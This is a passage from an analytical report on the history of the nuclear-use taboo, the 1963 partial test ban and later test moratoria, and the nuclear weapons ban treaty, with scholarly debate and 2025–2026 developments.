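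Five years later, during the Korean War, attitudes to the bomb had changed. When President Harry Truman gave the impression in November 1950 that he was considering atomic weapons, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. A State Department officer warned that the bomb had become "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", so the world would condemn its use even if it did no more damage than ordinary bombs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also had military objections. They had few bombs to spare from the defence of Europe, saw few good targets in Korea, and feared that a disappointing result would make the weapon less frightening elsewhere. On this evidence, the taboo was one of several reasons for not using the bomb, and not obviously the decisive one.

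The clearest evidence comes from Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. The National Security Council discussed using atomic weapons seven times in the spring of 1953. Eisenhower agreed with Dulles that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" around these weapons. On 31 March, Dulles admitted that world opinion made it impossible to use an atomic bomb then, and complained that the country was spending vast sums on weapons it could not use. The government kept part of that remark secret until 1996. The discussions were private, so neither man had any reason to describe a constraint he did not feel.

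The constraint might not have held. In May the council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China that called for driving Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions with mustard gas and then killing them with atomic weapons. A few weeks later China accepted terms for a truce. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo prevented casual use of the bomb and gained time, but that the bomb went unused partly because of Chinese restraint.

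Vietnam is a harder test, because the United States lost. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later observed that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and railways, quite possibly killing fewer people than the war did. Yet when a White House aide listed seven ways to speed up progress in 1967, the last was to lay waste to part of North Vietnam with low-yield nuclear weapons, which the aide called "virtually unthinkable".

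In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, described to State Department planners hypothetical weapons that would use a nuclear explosion just to propel metal projectiles or conventional payloads, so the target would suffer only conventional effects. In one version the explosion would take place inside the United States. The planners opposed all of them, which is hard to explain by fear of fallout or civilian deaths at the target.

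President Richard Nixon had no such scruples about using nuclear weapons. In the autumn of 1969, his advisers drew up a plan called Duck Hook for a massive assault on North Vietnam, possibly with nuclear strikes on the main passes of the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Nixon cancelled it after huge anti-war protests that October. Tannenwald sees little reason to think he would have held back if secrecy had been possible. The record is unclear. Nixon said in 1985 that he had considered using nuclear weapons four times, once to end the Vietnam War, but Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, denied that the government had ever considered it in any concrete crisis.

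By 1991, American leaders barely considered using nuclear weapons. At Camp David that winter, before the fighting began, President George H. W. Bush ruled out answering an Iraqi chemical attack with either nuclear or chemical weapons. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly dismissed the nuclear option with "we just don't do things like that." But American forces were winning without nuclear weapons, so leaders were not tempted to break the rule. In *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) thought that if Iraqi chemical attacks had devastated American troops, and the president had felt obliged to escalate, the military would have chosen nuclear weapons.

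The Gulf War also gives some support to the objection that a narrow norm legitimizes whatever it leaves out. The coalition dropped an average of 5,800 tons of conventional bombs a day for 43 days, and its destruction of Iraq's electricity and water systems led to large numbers of civilian deaths. Tannenwald reports that official and private commentary often held that conventional forces could do equivalent damage without the moral drawback of nuclear weapons. She calls this a "permissive" effect of the taboo.

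### The case against a taboo

Deterrence can explain more than the simple version suggests, since a government may fear its opponent's allies as well as its opponent. American leaders worried that using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would bring in China, and that a war with China might in turn bring in the Soviet Union. During the Korean War, the United States needed its bombs more for Europe. Even a government without scruples might therefore have held back in both wars. These explanations fit Eisenhower and Dulles less well. They worried more about public opinion than about Soviet retaliation, and they were not short of bombs, since the American stockpile had grown from 250 in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953.

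Another possibility is that the weapons were of little military use. Most American troops in Korea had no training in nuclear warfare, and a 1951 exercise confirmed how hard it would be to find massed enemy soldiers in time to hit them. Tannenwald replies that Truman's reluctance had itself slowed the army's preparations. She adds that officers who wanted to use the bomb tended to find good targets, while those who opposed it found none. Both points are plausible, but if military reasons for restraint count as effects of the taboo, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. Vietnam is better evidence for her argument, because the Joint Chiefs thought tactical nuclear weapons would be useful there and civilian leaders still refused to use them.

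The political scientist Scott Sagan attributes non-use mainly to prudence, including leaders' fear that others would follow their example, and gives morality little role. But Tannenwald found scant evidence of this fear in the early 1950s, and Schelling did not recall it as an important consideration in Korea. It became prominent in the 1960s, when governments began to worry about the spread of nuclear weapons, so it explains later restraint better than it explains how restraint began.

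In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), T. V. Paul combines several of these explanations. He argues that "taboo" is the wrong word because people obey a real taboo without reasoning about it and communities punish anyone who breaks it, whereas governments plan openly for nuclear use and international law does not explicitly forbid it. He calls non-use a tradition, which grew from an appreciation of how terrible the weapons are and from governments' fear that using them would damage their reputations. Each decision to hold back then made the next one easier. In his account, moral arguments matter mostly because scientists, peace movements and leaders of developing countries used them to increase the damage that nuclear use would do to a state's reputation. Paul also notes that the norms against chemical and biological weapons have much stronger legal backing than the nuclear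 one, yet states have violated them more widely.

Whether nuclear restraint is a tradition or a taboo affects how long one should expect it to last. Sagan argues that a single violation can easily disrupt a tradition, while a taboo is more robust. Tannenwald argues that the nuclear norm could survive a breach, since other states might treat it as an aberration and recoil. But she concedes that even limited use could set a fatal precedent, because there are few states, everyone would see the violation, and they have few ways to contain its effects. This puts her fairly close to Sagan in practice.

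Schelling's account depends least on anyone's motives. He calls non-use a convention, meaning that nuclear weapons are different because everyone expects everyone else to treat them as different. By the end of the 1950s the smallest nuclear weapons were less powerful than the largest ordinary bombs, so size cannot explain the distinction. The line between nuclear and ordinary weapons works because it is easy to see and because anyone who crosses it a little has no obvious place to stop. Armies respect other such lines. During the Korean War, Chinese aircraft from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets, to keep to an unwritten rule that bombing raids started from North Korea.

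Schelling's best evidence is Soviet military spending. Throughout the 1960s the Soviet Union officially denied that a European war could stay non-nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in a nuclear war. NATO was building up its own conventional forces at the same time. Schelling regards this as unsigned, even unacknowledged, arms control. By the standards of costly signalling, the spending is more credible than most declarations. It doesn't show moral conviction, however, since Soviet leaders had a simple interest in avoiding the devastation of their country.

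These explanations are not really mutually exclusive. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a recent article in *International Organization*, argues that sorting them into "rationalist" and "normative" hides distinct routes to non-use.

Historians cannot settle how much the taboo contributed, because nobody can observe a Cold War without it. Tannenwald thinks some government would probably have used the bomb if there had been no stigma. The detailed evidence also comes only from the United States. It relied on nuclear weapons more than any other country, which makes it a hard test of the taboo, but the test is easier because its leaders answered to voters and a free press. The evidence from other countries is suggestive. Tannenwald cites the historian Avner Cohen's view that moral inhibitions, along with prudence, made Israeli leaders reluctant to consider nuclear use in the wars of 1967 and 1973. Pakistan,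 which has weaker conventional forces than India, rejected an Indian offer of a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

### Who built the norm

Truman deserves some of the credit for the taboo. On 10 August 1945, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, he ordered a halt to further atomic attacks and told the cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he gave custody of the bombs to a civilian commission instead of the armed forces. Tannenwald suspects that if Eisenhower had been president first, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all.

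In 1948, a UN commission then put the bomb in a special category by defining "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. American officials had drafted the phrase behind this category, and the engineer who wrote it, Vannevar Bush, said he had mainly biological weapons in mind. Tannenwald sees the category as the basis on which the taboo developed, according to *Keeping a Tight Lid on Pandora's Box*, the Arms Control Association's review of her work.

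The Eisenhower administration spent most of the 1950s trying to undo the nuclear taboo. In an October 1953 policy paper, it declared nuclear weapons to be "as available for use as other munitions". Dulles argued in speeches and articles that small nuclear weapons could spare civilians, and officials suppressed information about radiation. The campaign failed, and by 1957 Dulles conceded that world opinion was not ready for nuclear use in local wars. Schelling remarks that a government cannot abolish a convention by announcing that it is gone, because the convention exists in other people's minds.

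Later governments and their critics defended the taboo even where breaking it looked harmless. The United States gave up "peaceful" nuclear explosions for digging canals and harbours in the 1970s, partly because they would accustom people to nuclear blasts. Critics of the neutron bomb, a small weapon that kills by radiation and does relatively little damage to buildings, feared that it would seem too usable, and President Jimmy Carter did not put it into production. Schelling recalls that arms controllers dismissed, without argument, a plan to generate electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs underground. A rule against only large or dirty weapons would have invited disputes about which weapons it covered.

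Law supported the norm but did not quite create it. On 24 November 1961 the UN General Assembly passed resolution 1653, the first in a series that called for a ban on using nuclear weapons and equated their use with crimes against humanity. The Western nuclear powers consistently opposed such resolutions. In 1967 the United States accepted its first legal restriction on nuclear use when it joined the agreement on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America. In 1978 it and other nuclear powers made a political commitment not to use the weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

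In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found the use or threat of nuclear weapons "generally" unlawful, but could not say definitively whether this applied to a state acting in extreme self-defence when its survival was at stake. That leaves a large gap, since most nuclear states say they keep the weapons for roughly this purpose. Tannenwald argues that treaties and resolutions still matter as they accumulate, because a government that wanted to use the bomb would have to justify itself in more and more forums. So although no treaty forbids nuclear use among the nuclear powers, several narrower treaties helped strengthen the taboo.

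### What the abolitionists contributed

Many of the people who promoted the taboo against using nuclear weapons wanted to abolish them. The UN's first resolution, in January 1946, called for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons. In 1949 citizens of Hiroshima broke the rules of the American occupation to hold the first rally for abolition. The Stockholm petition of 1950, which demanded that governments prohibit nuclear weapons, quickly collected 500 million signatures. From 1954, fear of fallout from weapons tests turned such demands into a mass movement, whose leaders in Britain treated disarmament as above all a moral question.

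The antinuclear movement did not achieve abolition, and the arsenals kept growing. But Tannenwald credits it with teaching the public about radiation and making national leaders justify their nuclear policies. American public opinion turned against first use in the mid-1950s, well before most policymakers did. In August 1958, Eisenhower told his advisers that world opinion was more powerful than the new thermonuclear weapons in obliging the United States to follow certain policies.

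There is also some direct evidence that large demands produced smaller concessions. In the 1960s, non-aligned states at the UN pressed for a complete ban on nuclear use. American arms control officials argued for offering them limited assurances, partly because this would help the United States resist promising never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States made the limited promise in 1978. This is close to the result campaigners hope for when they demand a complete ban, although the government was also using a small promise to hold off a larger one.

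The history is therefore not a clear example of either strategy. Non-use is a narrow norm, but the United States, the leading nuclear power, resisted it at first for about fifteen years, against opponents who wanted much more, and has never accepted a general legal ban on use. Truman's reluctance, however, came before the mass movement. Communist-led campaigners organized the petition, and the Soviet Union promoted it to discredit weapons on which the United States depended more heavily. Tannenwald thinks the combination of Soviet propaganda and broad agreement with it mattered, because Washington could have dismissed the propaganda more easily on its own. Her evidence cannot show how much more abolitionists contributed than a campaign against nuclear use alone would have.

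The norm also formed after two nuclear attacks, when people knew what the weapon did to a city. Schelling quotes the physicist Alvin Weinberg's hope that Hiroshima was acquiring something like religious meaning. We cannot tell from the nuclear record whether states would have learned the same restraint without those attacks. This seriously limits how well the record applies to AI, where advocates of both strategies want rules in place before a disaster.

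### How strong the taboo is now

In 2005 Tannenwald listed developments that might unravel the taboo, including doctrines that gave nuclear weapons new roles, governments that used nuclear threats as a policy tool, and small warheads that blurred the line with conventional weapons. Much recent commentary describes the same developments.

Russia's threats during its war in Ukraine prompted most of the concern about the taboo. E-International Relations' *From Hiroshima to Ukraine* (2025) describes them as calibrated to keep NATO out and to freeze Russia's territorial gains. CISAC, Stanford University's security centre, published *Russia's invasion of Ukraine has eroded the nuclear taboo*, and Wavell Room's *The Gradual Erosion of the Nuclear Taboo* (2025) sees the same trend in how leaders talk about nuclear use and in the weakening of nuclear diplomacy. World Politics Review's *The War in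 Ukraine May Actually Be Strengthening the Nuclear Taboo* suggests the opposite, and reports on a meeting where leading scholars discussed how much damage the war had done. An article in Lawfare accepts that deterrence discourages nuclear use in some circumstances but calls the taboo "alleged".

Assessments from 2026 are mostly gloomier. *The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, says that explicit threats by world leaders are quickly weakening the taboo. Hoekema (2026), in *Strengthen the Nuclear Taboo*, sees a growing feeling that nuclear weapons are "normal". When New START expired in February, the UN secretary-general called the risk of nuclear use the highest in decades, according to GIS Reports' *Nuclear deterrence after arms control collapse*.

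On 7 April, President Trump threatened to destroy Iran's "civilization" if it did not comply with American demands. In *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime* (2026), an analysis reposted by nuclear-news, Frank von Hippel and Seyed Hossein Mousavian interpret this as a barely veiled threat of nuclear attack on Iranian cities.

Most of these are brief judgements by people who want to protect the norm, and they rely heavily on what leaders say. Tannenwald inferred the taboo from what leaders said, so by her method these statements count as evidence. But leaders also made nuclear threats while the taboo was growing. The United States conspicuously shipped nuclear artillery to Taiwan in the 1950s, and in 1991 it hinted at nuclear retaliation against Iraq although Bush had privately ruled it out. Nuclear threats frighten people partly because they do not regard nuclear weapons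 as ordinary.

A better sign of the taboo's decline would be officials who no longer felt that nuclear use needed special justification. That makes the Pentagon's current review of nuclear strategy more worrying than any single outburst. Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary leading it, wants to expand the president's options for "any conceivable escalation scenario". The analyst Joe Cirincione warns that this could blur the line between nuclear and conventional forces (nuclear-news, *'Blurring line between conventional, nuclear forces'*, 2026). The taboo survived the policy paper of 1953, which was more strongly worded than Colby's remarks. But Eisenhower faced a public that was turning against first use, whereas *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment, found that Americans had only a weak aversion to nuclear use.

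## The partial test ban after the failure of general disarmament plans

Governments tried and failed for seventeen years to abolish nuclear weapons before they agreed on any limit to testing them. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and that rule has outlasted the Cold War.

### Plans to disarm everyone

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to a new UN commission on atomic energy. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the weapons, destroy existing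 stocks within three months, and work out the details of control later.

Neither government would go first, because Washington did not want to disarm without inspections and Stalin did not want foreign inspectors while the Soviet Union had no bomb. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union vetoed it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

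Nikita Khrushchev went further in 1959, when he proposed "general and complete disarmament" within four years. States would keep only the forces they needed for order at home. Ten countries began talks in Geneva in March 1960, but the Soviet bloc walked out in June. In September 1961 the American negotiator John McCloy and his Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, agreed on the principles that disarmament should proceed in stages, give neither side an advantage and take place under strict international control. The UN General Assembly endorsed the McCloy–Zorin principles unanimously.

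The agreement hid the old dispute over inspection. McCloy wanted inspectors to check the weapons a state kept as well as the ones it destroyed, since a state could otherwise hide as many as it liked. Zorin answered that inspecting the weapons of a country that was still armed would be espionage. The draft treaties of 1962 were no closer to each other. The Soviet draft began by eliminating missiles, bombers and foreign bases, where the United States was ahead. The American draft began with a 30 percent cut across the board, which would have preserved that lead for years.

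### A halt without a treaty

A ban on nuclear tests was a smaller demand than general disarmament. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, made the first formal proposal for one in 1954, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025). In summer 1958, scientists from both blocs concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could police a complete ban fairly well. The three governments that then had nuclear weapons agreed to negotiate a ban and to stop testing in the meantime.

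The nuclear powers hurried to finish their tests before the moratorium began. Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, compiled for the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, lists 116 explosions in 1958 and none in 1959. The moratorium covered every kind of test and had the support of every state that then had nuclear weapons. But it was only a political commitment, with no inspections, and it lasted less than three years. Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

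The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, less than three weeks after East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall. It set off 58 explosions in the air or under water that year, including the largest ever, of about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks, and McCloy and Zorin published their principles for disarming the whole world five days after the American tests resumed. So a broad promise not to test, made by all the critical states, failed in its first serious crisis, which counts against the idea that acceptance by the major powers is enough to make restraint last.

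### Fallout and the campaign against it

On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Its fallout contaminated people in the Marshall Islands and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Until then most people had thought of nuclear tests as distant events.

The UN set up a scientific committee on radiation in 1955. UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016) credits the committee's first report with laying the scientific grounds for the 1963 treaty. Scientists paid particular attention to strontium-90, which collects in children's bones and teeth because the body absorbs it much like calcium. Starting in 1958, volunteers in St Louis collected hundreds of thousands of milk teeth so that laboratories could measure the strontium-90 in them.

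The doses were small, so the argument turned on how to count harm spread over very many people. In 1958 Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, estimated the damage from the radioactive carbon that 50 megatons of tests would leave in the air. In a future population of 30 billion, he calculated, it would at first seriously harm about 40 people a year. The carbon has a half-life of about 5,700 years, so the harm fades very slowly, and the total is

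$$40 \times \frac{5700}{\ln 2} \approx 330{,}000 \text{ people.}$$

Nobody could ever identify the victims. Defenders of testing often rejected the calculation, arguing that very small doses do no harm.

In January 1958, the chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The mass movement against fallout grew through new organizations such as SANE in the United States and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain, though its radicals and moderates disagreed about how much to demand. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, later gave the campaigners much of the credit for moving Kennedy towards a treaty.

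It is hard to say how much public pressure contributed to the partial test ban. The treaty banned the tests that caused most of the fallout, as one would expect if governments were responding to public fear. But each side could also detect those tests without inspectors, so generals with no interest in public opinion might have drafted much the same treaty.

### Why the smaller ban was acceptable

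Narrowing the proposed ban was not enough to produce an agreement. Eisenhower proposed a ban on tests in the lower atmosphere in April 1959. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961 and a somewhat broader one in August 1962. Khrushchev rejected all three. Several conditions had changed by the summer of 1963.

A ban that left out underground tests had always been easier to verify, because it needed no inspections. A test in the air scatters debris that other countries can collect outside the tester's borders, and an American aircraft had detected the first Soviet bomb that way in 1949. Underground tests usually leave only a tremor. In 1959 American physicists worked out that a bomb exploded inside a large cavity would shake the ground much less, so even a good network of seismometers might miss it. The United States therefore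 insisted on visiting the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it had lowered its demand from 20 inspections a year to seven, while Khrushchev offered two or three. The Arms Control Association names this dispute over numbers as the reason the comprehensive talks failed.

Both powers had also just collected a lot of test data. Governments set off 178 nuclear explosions in 1962, more than in any other year, and 117 of them were in the air or under water. The United States already knew how to continue testing underground, having carried out its first fully contained test there in 1957 and 57 underground tests in 1962.

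The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, and they mentioned a test ban in the letters they exchanged to end it. But the talks that followed stalled over inspections, so the crisis alone doesn't explain the treaty. Khrushchev's quarrel with China also mattered. A Chinese delegation was in Moscow in July 1963 for talks that broke down while the American and British negotiators were arriving. In June Kennedy had promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others didn't, and in early July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. The negotiators then reached agreement in only ten days, and the three governments signed the treaty on 5 August.

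The partial test ban had some depth by the standard that Downs and colleagues use, at least for the Soviet Union, which gave up a kind of testing it still needed. It had made only two underground tests before the treaty, and its total number of tests fell from 79 in 1962 to none in 1963 and nine in 1964. American generals disliked losing the chance to test large weapons and missile defences in the air, and the physicist Edward Teller testified against the treaty.

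The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on four conditions, one of which was a vigorous programme of underground tests, which the treaty still allowed. Kennedy agreed, and his promise of more underground testing helped win support for the treaty. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

### What changed after 1963

SIPRI's counts show how sharply testing moved underground. The figures for the air include a few tests under water.

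| Year | In the air | Underground | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 101 | 15 | Rush before the moratorium |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | Moratorium |
| 1961 | 59 | 12 | Moratorium ends in September |
| 1962 | 117 | 61 | Busiest year |
| 1963 | 4 | 46 | Treaty signed in August |
| 1964 | 1 | 59 | First Chinese test |
| 1974 | 10 | 45 | Last French tests in the air |
| 1980 | 1 | 53 | Last Chinese test in the air |
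| 1992 | 0 | 8 | Last American test |

The three original parties have carried out no known atmospheric tests since the treaty was signed in 1963. France and China refused to sign, and between them they carried out 69 more. France stopped in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had taken it to the International Court of Justice. The court ruled that France's public statements that it would stop were legally binding. China carried out its last atmospheric test in 1980. Both countries therefore came to follow a treaty they had not joined, France after eleven years and China after seventeen. By then both had learned to test underground, so the example of the other powers was not their only reason for stopping.

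There may have been one serious breach. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash over the southern oceans. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* cites strong evidence that it was a nuclear test, probably by Israel with help from South Africa, both parties to the treaty. No government has officially said so.

Fallout levels dropped quickly. Atmospheric tests released about 428 megatons in total, equal to roughly 29,000 Hiroshima bombs, according to *Migration Behavior of 90Sr in the Soil–Plant System and Phytoremediation*. Debris from the largest explosions took a year or more to come down, so fallout peaked after the testing. *Nuclear contamination sources in surface air of Finnish Lapland in 1965–2011* dates the maximum there to 1963. UN scientists estimate that the average person's dose from all fallout also peaked that year, at about 0.11 millisieverts, or roughly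 a twentieth of natural background radiation, and is now a small fraction of that peak. The dose from tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, fell from 7.2 microsieverts in 1962 to 0.01 in 1999, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment.

*Plutonium from Above-Ground Nuclear Tests in Milk Teeth* reports 7.7 microbecquerels of plutonium per gram of calcium in the milk teeth of Swiss children born in 1955, 2.6 in those born in 1964 and between 1.1 and 1.6 in those born in 1968. The level had already dropped to 4.7 for children born in 1958, before either the moratorium or the treaty, so the treaty can't account for the whole decline.

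### Did it lead to a full ban or delay one?

One argument against the partial test ban is that its three signatories kept testing underground. They conducted 1,199 underground tests from 1964 onwards, two-thirds of all the nuclear explosions they ever made, and used them to design new warheads, including ones small enough for a single missile to carry several. The test-ban movement shrank because the treaty had removed the harm that most alarmed the public, radioactive fallout in food such as milk. A complete ban took another 33 years. The treaty may also have made underground testing look respectable, which fits the broader objection that narrow rules legitimize whatever they omit.

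This argument assumes that a complete ban was available in 1963, and it probably wasn't. The two sides were only four inspections apart, at three and seven, but they also had not settled how inspectors would work. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate as well. If fifteen of the senators who voted for the partial ban had opposed a complete one, it would have failed, and Kennedy could not have won over the generals by promising them underground tests. The argument that the treaty weakened public pressure is stronger, though the Vietnam War also drew away many of the same activists.

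Supporters reply that the treaty gave later negotiators something to build on. Its preamble committed the parties to seek an end to all tests, and the preamble of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated that commitment. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts how this threshold treaty stalled in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. It did not enter into force until 1990.

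Non-aligned governments tried to turn the partial ban into a complete one. They used its amendment procedure to call a conference in January 1991, and a large majority wanted to continue the work. But any amendment needed the consent of all three original parties, which gave each of them a veto, and the United States and Britain refused.

The 1963 partial ban had fairly little to do with the eventual end of testing. President Carter's talks on a complete ban failed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet Union stopped testing on its own from August 1985 to February 1987, according to the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, but the United States did not follow. Then a mass movement in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had conducted 468 of its 715 tests, helped close the main test site there, and Moscow declared a new moratorium in October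 1991. American campaigners used this to get a matching moratorium through Congress, according to the Arms Control Association. President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed it in October 1992, a few days after the last American test.

Governments again collected the test data they wanted before accepting a ban. France broke its moratorium to conduct six more tests in 1995 and 1996, and China conducted its last in July 1996, two months before signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). The UN General Assembly had approved the CTBT by 158 votes to 3. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, however small, but permits subcritical experiments, in which no self-sustaining chain reaction occurs.

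The CTBT still limits the major powers' ability to develop new weapons. According to a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences study cited by the Arms Control Association, even experienced nuclear states would be unlikely to deploy radically new strategic weapons without several tests of many kilotons each. Computer simulation and decades of data have made this limit easier to accept, much as the option of testing underground did for the 1963 treaty. The partial ban seems to have helped the complete one mainly by keeping it on the agenda until the major powers could accept an end to testing.

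### The moratorium in late 2026

The CTBT has never entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of them have not ratified: the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted the same status as the United States and would not test unless the Americans did first, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). The treaty has 188 signatories, and *A Treaty Untested by Time* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, puts the number of ratifications at 179.

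States have tested less than the legal position suggests. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and then declared moratoria, and only North Korea has openly tested in this century, most recently in September 2017. The other nuclear powers' restraint has already lasted about ten times as long as the 1958 moratorium, and it has the support of a signed treaty and a worldwide monitoring network, which the moratorium lacked.

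On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary suggested that he meant subcritical experiments, but the White House did not confirm this. On 31 October the United States cast the only vote against the UN's annual resolution in support of the CTBT.

In February 2026 American officials accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffling the signal, the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* reports. Muffling had worried American physicists in 1959. The alleged yield was ten tons of TNT, roughly 1/1,500 of the Hiroshima bomb. China denies the accusation, and the monitoring data are inconclusive, according to *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026).

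The argument for resuming tests is about fairness. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) quotes a senior American official who told a UN conference that Russia and China were breaking their own moratoria. If so, the United States is observing a rule that its rivals ignore. But experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States has conducted more than a thousand tests and China 45, so an open resumption would probably help China more. Both arguments could be right, since a rival may be cheating a little under a rule that still benefits the United States.

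Washington is preparing for several outcomes at once. According to Kimball, an internal plan of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, provides for carrying out Trump's order before the end of 2028. In August the State Department's Christopher Yeaw argued that suspected Chinese tests justify the preparations while the government pursues arms control (Salem, 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). On 30 September the NNSA set off conventional explosives under the Nevada desert to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the administration was pressing China for mutual visits to nuclear sites.

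Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said on 15 November that Moscow favours keeping the moratoria but would respond in kind to a test by the United States or anyone else, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia Will Take Measures if Nuclear Tests Resume, Says Ulyanov* (2026). One test could therefore lead to others. No government had openly broken the moratorium by early December 2026.

The older, narrower rule looks safer. In February, Yeaw defended a return to testing but ruled out "Ivy Mike-style atmospheric testing", a reference to a huge American explosion in 1952, and mocked arms controllers for suggesting it, according to ARY News' *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests*. The current dispute is about very small underground explosions, which the 1963 negotiators left out of the ban because they could not agree on inspections. The CTBT would allow short-notice inspections,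 but only after all nine missing states ratify it.

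## What weapons bans have done when major powers stayed out

The three governments that signed the partial test ban in 1963 also wrote it, and they left out whatever they could not accept. Since the 1990s, smaller states have instead written treaties without waiting for the most heavily armed countries, banning anti-personnel landmines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017. The United States, Russia and China have joined none of them. Supporters hoped that each ban would eventually change how countries outside it behave. The evidence on whether this happens covers nearly three decades for landmines but less than one for nuclear weapons.

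### The nuclear ban treaty so far

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) grew out of three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, which Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted in 2013 and 2014. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations that followed. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty. Singapore abstained, and the Netherlands, the only NATO member that took part, voted against. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, after 50 states had ratified it.

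According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026), the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) fell behind older treaties on weapons of mass destruction about three and a half years after it opened for signature. It has since grown roughly as fast as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention did at the same age. The comparison is a little generous to the TPNW, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain belonged to both the other treaties from the start.

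No member appears to be breaking the TPNW. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026) identifies 43 states that in 2025 did something the treaty forbids, none of them members. But 152 states, about twice the membership, already behave as the treaty requires, so the members' compliance is weak evidence that the treaty restrains them.

All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the nuclear ban treaty's first review conference, while 46 other governments attended as observers, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The members agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. Their declaration attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference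 Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

The members then made a more modest request, calling on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warning that AI in command and early-warning systems could raise the risks. Speakers at a forum before the conference had worried that AI would leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). Governments that reject deterrence altogether thus requested almost the same narrow norm that Biden and Xi had affirmed in Lima, so supporting a ban evidently doesn't stop states from supporting a narrower rule.

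### How the ban is supposed to reach outsiders

The treaty's supporters do not expect the nuclear powers to sign soon. They hope to make nuclear weapons so disreputable that allies, banks and voters withdraw their support, which would make the arsenals harder to maintain.

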